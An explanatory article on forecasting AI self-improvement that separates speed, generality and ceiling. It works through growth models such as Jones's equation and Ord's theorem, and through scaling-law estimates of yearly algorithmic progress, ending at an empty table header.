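# Forecasting AI self-improvement: separate estimates of speed, generality and ceiling

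## What is being forecast when AI helps to build AI

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, testing and training better AI systems. It creates a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which a better system does more of the research and the research produces a still better system. Leading AI companies already run a partly automated version of this loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, records that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

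Forecasters disagree widely about where the loop leads, but some of the disagreement is only about terminology. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from one model's abilities to the next model. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a loop with no humans in it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it broadly enough to cover cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. That sense is the most useful for forecasters, because they can accept that the loop exists and still ask how fast it runs, what it improves and where it stops.

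### One turn of the loop

A turn starts when a researcher has an idea, for example that a different mix of training text would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to try it. The team trains small models with and without the change, compares them, and often drops the idea. The changes that survive go into a large training run, which engineers watch for crashes. Then the team tests the finished model's ability and safety. The next turn begins when the company puts the new model to work on its own research, which Toner and colleagues found often happens before release.

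Ord calls the length of one turn of the self-improvement loop the generation time. It depends heavily on what the AI is improving: seconds for the instructions and tools around a model, months for the main training process, and decades for a new way of printing chips.

How much of this work AI now does varies from step to step. It does most of the coding. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase was above 80 per cent in May 2026. Anthropic also says that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified well. Claude also helps to keep training running. When training jobs began to fail by the tens of thousands after a software upgrade, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with little explanation, and in about two hours it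 traced the fault to a single debugging setting. In evaluation, laboratories use language models at massive scale to grade other models' outputs and to filter training data.

People still contribute most by choosing what to work on. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. But humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models. Anthropic's researchers also still decide which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

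In September 2026, Anthropic published a single figure for the work as a whole, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). There is evidence that such help already speeds up research, but the share of work done by AI does not measure the speed-up. For example, a laboratory could hand 90 per cent of its tasks to AI and still spend most of its time waiting for the other 10 per cent to be finished.

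### The basic quantities

A laboratory uses training compute for the final training of a model and experiment compute for the trial runs that come before it. Experiment compute can be much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

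Now someone at the laboratory finds a training method that reaches the same ability with 50 units. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, has doubled. Such savings accumulate, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text.

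The laboratory can get the same result with less compute, or it can keep using 100 units and get the result that would have taken 200 units with the old method. In the second case its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is 200 units. AI researchers working purely in software can raise efficiency directly, while increasing training compute takes more chips, electricity and money.

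The last term is elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. Economists describe the feedback loop as a chain of elasticities, from efficiency to ability, from ability to research output, and from research output back to efficiency, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole loop.

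### Good's argument and what it takes for granted

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument for an explosive loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord points out that the process has to repeat, with the second machine building a third and the third a fourth, a step Good leaves implicit.

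Even if all of that is true, including that the process repeats, it implies only a sequence of machines, each better than the one before. An intelligence explosion requires three more things, which Good assumes together.

One forecast is that progress speeds up. If each generation takes twice as long to design as the last because the easy ideas have gone, the machines keep getting better but progress slows down. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good on this point. They note that even when machines can do all the research, no explosion need follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input delays the process.

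Good makes generality part of his definition. His machine beats people at everything before it designs its first successor, so he never has to ask whether skill at building AI brings other skills with it. For real systems, that question is wide open. The loop requires only the abilities used in AI research, so a system could keep improving at those and carry the loop forward without becoming much better at anything else.

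Good's argument also depends on there being plenty of room for improvement above the starting point. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yields a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded for ever, these gains come to only about 21 per cent, even though every machine is better than its maker, as Good requires.

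Chalmers, a philosopher, had already separated the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and because each interval is half the last, they add up to only four years. Chalmers calls the two explosions "logically independent" because machines could think ever faster without becoming more intelligent, or become more intelligent while thinking at a constant speed. By "speed" he means the rate at which a machine thinks, but a forecaster wants to know the rate at which AI improves. More intelligent machines may raise that rate as much as faster ones.

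Chalmers comes closer to the question of generality when he drops the assumption that intelligence is one thing. His argument then needs a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a separate claim that the capacities people care about will increase with it. He finds the second claim more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and leaves open how far these capacities are correlated.

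### Speed, generality and ceiling

Speed is how much faster AI progress runs because AI does research. It has two parts, which need separate estimates. The present speed-up is the current multiple. A speed-up of two means that six months bring the progress that would otherwise take a year. Compounding is whether that multiple grows or fades as the systems improve. A laboratory that automates its coding once, doubles its pace and stays there has a large speed-up and no compounding. Another laboratory's speed-up might be too small to notice this year but rise with every model it builds. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes much the same distinction between an initial speed-up and later acceleration. Forethought also treats how sudden the transition is, how fast growth is at its peak and how high the final plateau is as separate questions.

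Generality is how far gains from automated AI research carry over to abilities outside AI research. It is high if a system that gets much better at designing training runs also gets much better at chemistry, business strategy and persuasion. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants thought it obvious that a system highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected that each new field would first require costly data collection and adaptation.

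The ceiling is the total gain available before the loop runs out of improvements, with stated inputs such as computing power held fixed. Forethought distinguishes a loop in which AI improves only software from loops in which AI also designs better chips, or in which AI and robots build more of them. Software on a fixed stock of today's chips will run out of gains sooner than a loop that can add to the chips, so a ceiling means little unless its inputs are stated. Some ceilings are easy to calculate. If a piece of software uses half of what a chip can do, it can become at most twice as efficient. Others are hard to estimate, and Ord lists the limits of training data, of neural networks as an approach, of silicon as a material and of intelligence itself. He warns that people often tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limit of intelligence itself, when it might stall well below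 that.

Some writers ask whether the gains from automated research are "important". Usually they are asking about generality, or whether anything will change outside the AI companies. Sometimes they are asking what share of all AI progress research automation affects, which matters for both speed and the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI improves only one of two processes that training requires. If the two use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, training still needs half as much compute as before, and the burst of progress stalls until AI can help with the other.

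### Sorting by mechanism

Much of the literature divides recursive self-improvement by what the AI changes. It can improve a model's scaffolding, meaning its prompts, tools and memory, without changing the model. It can improve the research process that produces the next model. Or it can understand its own workings well enough to rewrite them, which is the older idea and the one many people still have in mind.

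Technical surveys divide self-improvement more finely. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates updates to scaffolding from updates to the underlying model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) distinguishes improvement while a system is in use from improvement of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It has separate categories for improving the judges used to decide what counts as better and for automating AI research as a whole.

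Engineers need to divide self-improvement by mechanism because each mechanism has its own bottlenecks. Forecasters also need separate estimates of speed, generality and ceiling, since two people can agree that laboratories are automating the research process and still disagree about all three. The mechanism is useful as evidence for those estimates. For example, an agent that redesigns its own scaffolding can complete an improvement cycle in seconds, but Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. That is a reason to forecast a short generation time and a low ceiling for that loop, but it is little evidence about a loop that trains new models.

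### When one of the three is low

If generality and the ceiling are high and speed is low, each new model is better at everything and no limit is in sight. Progress is slow because each generation takes months to train and experiments have to wait for a limited supply of chips. AI may end up far beyond human ability, but getting there takes many years, so people can test each generation and react to what they find.

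If generality is low but speed and the ceiling are both high, a laboratory could own systems that rewrite training code far better than any human, and improve at it every month, while their grasp of medicine or diplomacy barely improves. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence, contrary to what he calls almost the default story of AI progress. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, even if effective compute grows without limit.

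If speed and generality are high but the ceiling is low, progress suddenly becomes several times faster across every ability. Then the improvements run out, perhaps within months, and abilities level off until new chips arrive or someone finds a better basic design. The world could still change a great deal, as Anthropic expects major changes even from models frozen at their 2026 level. While the burst lasts, forecasters cannot tell from the rate of progress alone whether it is the start of a much longer climb.

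## How to put the three variables into one model

Most recent models of automated AI research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises the level of technology. The equation covers only speed, so adding a ceiling and a measure of generality requires further assumptions. Working through those assumptions shows which of the three quantities can change while the others stay fixed.

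### Jones's equation

With algorithmic efficiency in the place of technology, the equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

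The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as the technology advances. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and efficiency quadruples, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI laboratories have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

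With a fixed number of researchers, growth fades because ideas get harder to find. Growth stays steady only if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate, which happens when λ times the growth rate of research effort (L) equals β times the growth rate of efficiency (A). The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort is then λ/β. This ratio is the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A forecaster can therefore estimate r from two historical growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

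### Letting AI supply the labour

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the laboratory has a fixed stock of chips, C. If a gain in efficiency lets the same chips run proportionally more AI workers, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate of A is now proportional to A^(λ−β). A better algorithm adds workers, which raises the growth rate with strength λ, and it uses up an idea, which lowers the growth rate with strength β. There are three cases:

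- If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, growth fades. Efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If λ equals β, so that r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time.
- If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, growth accelerates.

For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the whole infinite series of doublings adds up to less than four years, much as in Solomonoff's example of computers that design faster computers. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before and the series never ends. (Readers of Ord should note that he uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His r is above 1 in exactly the same cases, but in this example it would be 1.2.)

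The equation also separates the two parts of speed. When AI takes over the research, L jumps, and the present speed-up is that jump raised to the power λ. A hundredfold rise in research labour gives only a tenfold speed-up if λ is 0.5. The speed afterwards depends on whether λ exceeds β.

### What the substitution assumes

Writing L = C × A is convenient, but it makes several strong assumptions at once.

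The simple model assumes that training efficiency and running efficiency are the same thing. But the number of AI workers depends on how much compute a finished model needs to run, whereas algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the compute needed to train one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore include a version in which AI improves the two kinds of efficiency separately. In that version, the additional feedback from running efficiency can make progress accelerate even when the feedback from training efficiency would not be enough on its own. Ord would call the simple model's runaway case a "labour explosion", because the model counts only additional workers. Progress might be faster if AI also became more intelligent.

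The substitution also assumes that AI can do every research task, and that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress then has two effects. For each one per cent rise in the level of AI technology, AI's output per unit of compute on the tasks it can do rises by η per cent, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. Growth keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

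λ × η > β

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. When σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so if people must still do a tenth of the work, AI can raise research output at most tenfold, however many copies are running. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same formula gives a limit of roughly 370-fold. A forecast that depends on partial automation is therefore very sensitive to σ.

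In the opposite, less familiar failure, AI learns to do nearly every research task but never becomes cheaper to run. The same chips must cover more tasks, so the AI workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. Tadepalli concludes that neither kind of progress can substitute for the other in the long run. He calls the automated share of tasks "capability", but they are all AI research tasks, so his condition applies to speed and doesn't settle generality.

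A third assumption is that λ stays constant however large the workforce becomes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. In his model, progress also depends on tools that let more workers contribute at once, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual condition on r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology improves, growth accelerates less sharply. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely, so an r above 1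 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

### Adding a starting jump and a limit

Jones's equation does not include a ceiling on progress. Even in the fading case, efficiency eventually passes any level, because a power law makes each improvement harder to find but never impossible. The combined model therefore needs another source for the ceiling.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add one by hand. Their scenario begins when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on. They measure "software" in units of labour, so software doubles when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies on the same chips. This lets them count gains in running cost, thinking speed and intelligence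 together, but they have to guess how many extra copies a cleverer model is worth.

Research in the model needs both thinking and experiments, combined as L^α × C^(1−α), where C is now experiment compute and α is the weight on thinking. This lowers the exponent on labour in the growth equation from λ to p = λ × α, and the return to research becomes r = p/β. With the model's central values of λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5, p is 0.3, so doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only about 23 per cent faster.

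The simulation then works as follows:

1. Take the time in which software has recently been doubling and divide it by the initial speed-up. This gives the length of the first doubling.
2. After each doubling, multiply the length of the next one by 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The factor is below one when r is above 1, so the doublings get shorter, and above one when r is below 1.
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero exactly at the ceiling.
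4. Repeat until software reaches the ceiling.

In one of the estimates behind the initial speed-up, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they also get in each other's way. Together, these amount to 900 times as much labour but make progress only about 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower central value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

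In this model, the present speed-up is independent of the other variables. Doubling it makes the entire process run twice as fast but doesn't change the final level of software. Compounding and the ceiling interact, because r falls as software approaches the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, measured in doublings, and progress then slows. If r starts at 2, progress accelerates until halfway. A more distant ceiling therefore makes the acceleration last longer and go further, so two forecasters who agree about today's r will predict different speeds next year if they disagree about the ceiling.

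This link comes from the third step, which is a modelling choice. Davidson and Houlden say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far below the ceiling because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might stay close to today's value until software is almost at its limit. In the second case, a forecaster watching progress would have very little warning.

Another version assumes that each new model needs a fresh training run. As software progress speeds up, training runs have to get shorter too, or they will limit the pace of progress. The company can shorten them by using some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner instead of to make the model better. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, it doubles after six in this version.

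### Separating research ability from other abilities

All of these models use a single number for how good the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues use two, one for narrow capability (the ability to improve algorithms) and one for broad capability (the ability to produce things of value in the wider economy). Better algorithms raise both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research.

Their condition for acceleration adds two effects of algorithmic efficiency on its own rate of improvement. The first is direct, because existing progress makes the next improvement easier or harder. In Jones's equation, this elasticity is 1 − β. The second works through AI's research ability. It equals the elasticity of narrow capability with respect to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of improvements with respect to narrow capability. If AI does all the research, as in the simple model above, this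 product is λ. Acceleration requires the two effects to sum to more than 1, which again means that λ exceeds β. METR identifies the effect of AI ability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model.

That condition doesn't include broad capability, so research can accelerate even if broad capability doesn't. To determine whether broad capability also accelerates, Cunningham and colleagues add a term they call a superelasticity, which measures how the effect of efficiency on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. If the effect stays constant, the term is zero and broad capability accelerates whenever research does. If the effect shrinks, the term is negative and broad capability may not accelerate even when research does.

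A low pass-through and a falling pass-through lead to different forecasts. If pass-through stays at 0.1, other abilities grow at a tenth of the rate of research ability, but they still speed up when it does. If pass-through starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero, other abilities may improve quickly at first and then stall while research ability continues to climb. Telling a stable pass-through from a declining one takes more than one measurement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a plausible cause of decline. More computing power and better algorithms might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while progress in other fields depends on data that nobody has collected.

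They acknowledge that dividing all abilities into two groups is a strong simplification. Faster progress on tasks whose results are easy to check would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. Spillovers to other fields could also come late. For instance, a narrow system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would then help in every field.

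Broad capability can still affect speed if computing power can grow. A model that is useful across the economy earns money that its owner can spend on chips, which speed up research and raise the ceiling set by the old stock. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such economic loops with the loops between different fields of research. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. So whether speed is independent of generality depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. The two are fully independent for a loop that improves software on a fixed stock of chips, but less so over periods long enough for a company to buy more.

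### Ord's theorem

The models so far treat feedback as continuous, so that an improvement adds to the AI workforce as soon as somebody finds it. In reality, it takes effect only at the next turn of the loop, which might be months away because of training. Ord's model treats each turn as a separate step that takes a generation time, T, and raises the system's capability by ΔA.

His theorem states exactly when capability in this model grows to infinity in a finite time. Two conditions must both hold:

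- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher's paradox about completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times do not have a finite total, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never passes that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish before some fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

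Failing one condition even slightly stops capability from reaching infinity in finite time, however easily the other is met. Ord gives two examples. In the first, the nth turn takes, say, 1/n months and multiplies capability by a factor that is itself growing explosively. The turns shrink towards zero length, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit, with a million turns taking about 14 months. Capability becomes enormous but is finite on every date. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability, so a million turns add about 14 units. Capability still reaches infinity, because these small gains add up without limit while the total time is finite, at about 100 months.

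In the version of Jones's equation with AI labour, any acceleration leads to infinity at a definite date, but in Ord's model it need not. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely because every kind of improvement takes some time to make. If each generation also multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth accelerates only until the generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is then a fast exponential and later levels off as the system approaches its ceiling.

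Forecasters should also distinguish generation time from doubling time, the time capability takes to double. If each turn takes three months and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time shrinks rapidly even though there are still only four turns a year. Forecasters need a record of when each turn starts and finishes to tell whether turns are getting shorter.

The theorem gives a precise sense in which speed and ceiling are separate, so knowing exactly how long every turn will take is not enough to work out how far the process goes. If there is a ceiling, the boundlessness condition fails however short the turns become. For example, if each generation in Chalmers's series of halving gains took half as long as the last, the whole infinite series would finish within a finite time, but only about 21 per cent above its starting point. A process that doubles once a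 year has no ceiling, but it does not produce an explosion.

But the rule that one condition cannot make up for the other applies only to reaching infinity, which Ord does not expect any real system to do. For a finite target, shorter steps can make up for smaller gains. A loop that doubles efficiency every month and a loop that quadruples it every two months both pass a thousandfold gain after ten months. The two sequences may also share a cause, since a company can use the same efficiency gain to shorten a training run or to train a better model, as in Davidson and Houlden's version with retraining. So the theorem shows that speed and ceiling are logically distinct, but whether they vary independently in practice is an empirical question.

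### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use in their rough calculation, and that software on existing chips can become at most 1,000 times as efficient as it is now. At the normal pace, it would reach that ceiling in ln 1,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 6.3 years.

If automation speeds up research by a constant factor, it divides this time by that factor. Raising the ceiling from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain only doubles the time, because a million is a thousand times a thousand.

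| Ceiling | Normal pace | Fourfold speed-up | Tenfold speed-up | Gain in other abilities at a pass-through of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 0.63 years | 2-fold |
| 1,000,000-fold | 12.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 years | 4-fold |

The last column assumes that research ability rises in proportion to efficiency. Pass-through is the share of the gain, measured in logarithms, that carries over to other fields. At a pass-through of 0.1, a thousandfold gain becomes a gain of 1,000^0.1, or about twofold, in other fields. At 0.5, it becomes about 32-fold. The speed-up doesn't affect this column because it changes only when the gain arrives. With a pass-through of 0.1, other fields gain the same twofold whether a laboratory reaches its ceiling in eight months or six years.

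These speed-ups apply to software alone. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, a fourfold speed-up in software with no new chips would only double the overall pace of AI progress.

A constant speed-up is the simplest case, but compounding changes the results a good deal. A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings. Each doubling takes about 7.6 months at the normal pace, and with a fourfold speed-up the first takes 1.9 months. If the rest take the same time, ten doublings need 19 months. If each is 10 per cent shorter than the last, they need 12 months, and if each is 10 per cent longer, 30 months. The millionfold ceiling is about twenty doublings, which need 38 months at a constant pace, 17 months if each doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and nine years if each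 is 10 per cent longer. Uncertainty about compounding matters far more when the ceiling is high, even though all three laboratories start with the same fourfold speed-up.

The total time also depends on how progress slows near the ceiling. The table assumes full speed until progress stops abruptly at the ceiling. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, with p at 0.3 and r starting at their central estimate of 1.2, the same fourfold start and thousandfold ceiling take about 29 months instead of 19. The first half of the doublings takes about nine months, and the final doubling alone takes more than eight.

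## How to measure algorithmic progress with scaling laws

The worked example assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Researchers infer that rate by estimating how much models should have improved from extra training compute alone, then attributing the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their estimates range from about 2 to about 60 times a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they count as a better method.

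### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into training it. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a language model called Chinchilla:

loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The term with N is the error that comes from too small a model, and the term with D is the error that comes from too little text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will put next. (These α and β have nothing to do with the ones in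 the growth models above.)

According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, the Chinchilla team based the formula on experiments with more than 400 models, which had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger model means less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) puts both exponents at about 0.35, which makes the best ratio about 20 tokens per parameter at any budget. Earlier advice had favoured larger models and less text. The Chinchilla team calculated that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, one of those larger models, would do better on the same budget if trained on four times as much text. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher.

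If a laboratory always trains on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D both grow with the square root of compute. The reducible loss, which is the loss above E, is then proportional to compute^(−0.175), so ten times as much compute reduces it by about a third.

### Efficiency as what compute does not explain

Suppose a laboratory has a model with a reducible loss of 0.50. A year later, it trains another with five times the compute, roughly the yearly growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for the most compute-intensive models. The new model's reducible loss is 0.31.

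1. The reducible loss has fallen by a factor of 0.50 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 1.61.
2. With the old methods, that would have taken 1.61^(1/0.175) ≈ 15 times as much compute.
3. The laboratory used only 5 times as much, so algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 15 ÷ 5 = 3.

Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. They use the Solow residual, which is the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. A residual contains everything the formula leaves out. In scaling-law estimates, that includes better algorithms, cleaner training text and any error in the estimate of how much compute a laboratory used.

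The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.175, the old methods would have needed 24 times the compute, and efficiency would have risen almost fivefold. With 0.20, efficiency would have roughly doubled. Real exponents are at least this uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists values from 0.092 to 0.154, from experiments that used different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens.

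### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Loss on ordinary text is a poor guide to whether a model can fix a bug or prove a theorem. Benchmarks come closer, but most of them become too easy within a few years, so no single benchmark covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. It predicts each score as

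score = σ(s × (ability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s describes how sharply scores on that benchmark climb as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the real results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test are still comparable, because other models took both tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fix both by choosing one benchmark as a reference. Epoch AI then rescales the numbers for the published index. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

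The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't assume any relationship between ability and compute. To measure that relationship, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that share the same data and methods and differ only in size. Across three generations of Llama, Meta's open models, ability rose by an average of 0.168 units (on the original scale) each time compute increased by a factor of e (about 2.72).

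Among leading models, the part of ability that compute does not explain rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing this rise by the slope gives 1.77 e-folds of compute a year, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold each year. Total ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data accounted for a little over half of the rise.

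Cunningham and colleagues estimate that scores on the published ECI scale rise by about 6.5 points per e-fold of compute. If an efficiency gain raises scores as much as an equal increase in compute, tripling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7 points, and a tenfold gain adds about 15. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from February 2025.

The 7-point estimate may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues take their slope from a regression across models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope for compute can include gains that came from the methods. Ho and colleagues measured their slope within model families for this reason.

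### Estimates of the yearly rate

The usual benchmark figure, about three times a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They multiplied N and D in the Chinchilla formula by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date, so that a newer model is treated as if it were larger and trained on more data. They then fitted the formula to the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

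Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced loss with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. From two families of open models, they estimated that one per cent more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45 per cent. In a rough version of their calculation, a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the trend from 2019 to 2025, grows 3.3-fold a year, which at that slope requires almost 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, efficiency has to grow 3.4-fold, close to the 3.5-fold they report.

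Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year for the whole training process, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho based this guess on his judgement after reviewing the literature, not on a new measurement, and he says it could change from one day to the next.

The highest figure, 60× per year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The paper takes a fixed level of ability, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. It repeats this for many levels and takes a weighted average. The weights strongly affect the result, and Epoch AI lists a median of only 16× per year for an estimate of this kind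 by Aaron Scher.

The newest figure is lower, at 2.5 times a year, which Tadepalli reached in October 2026 by combining four estimates. The estimate he considers most relevant is 3.2 times a year. It uses the prices of open models to infer how fast the compute needed to run a model that reaches a set score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. He prefers to measure the efficiency of running models because it determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on its chips, so his result is not evidence that progress in training efficiency has slowed.

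| Estimate | Evidence | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
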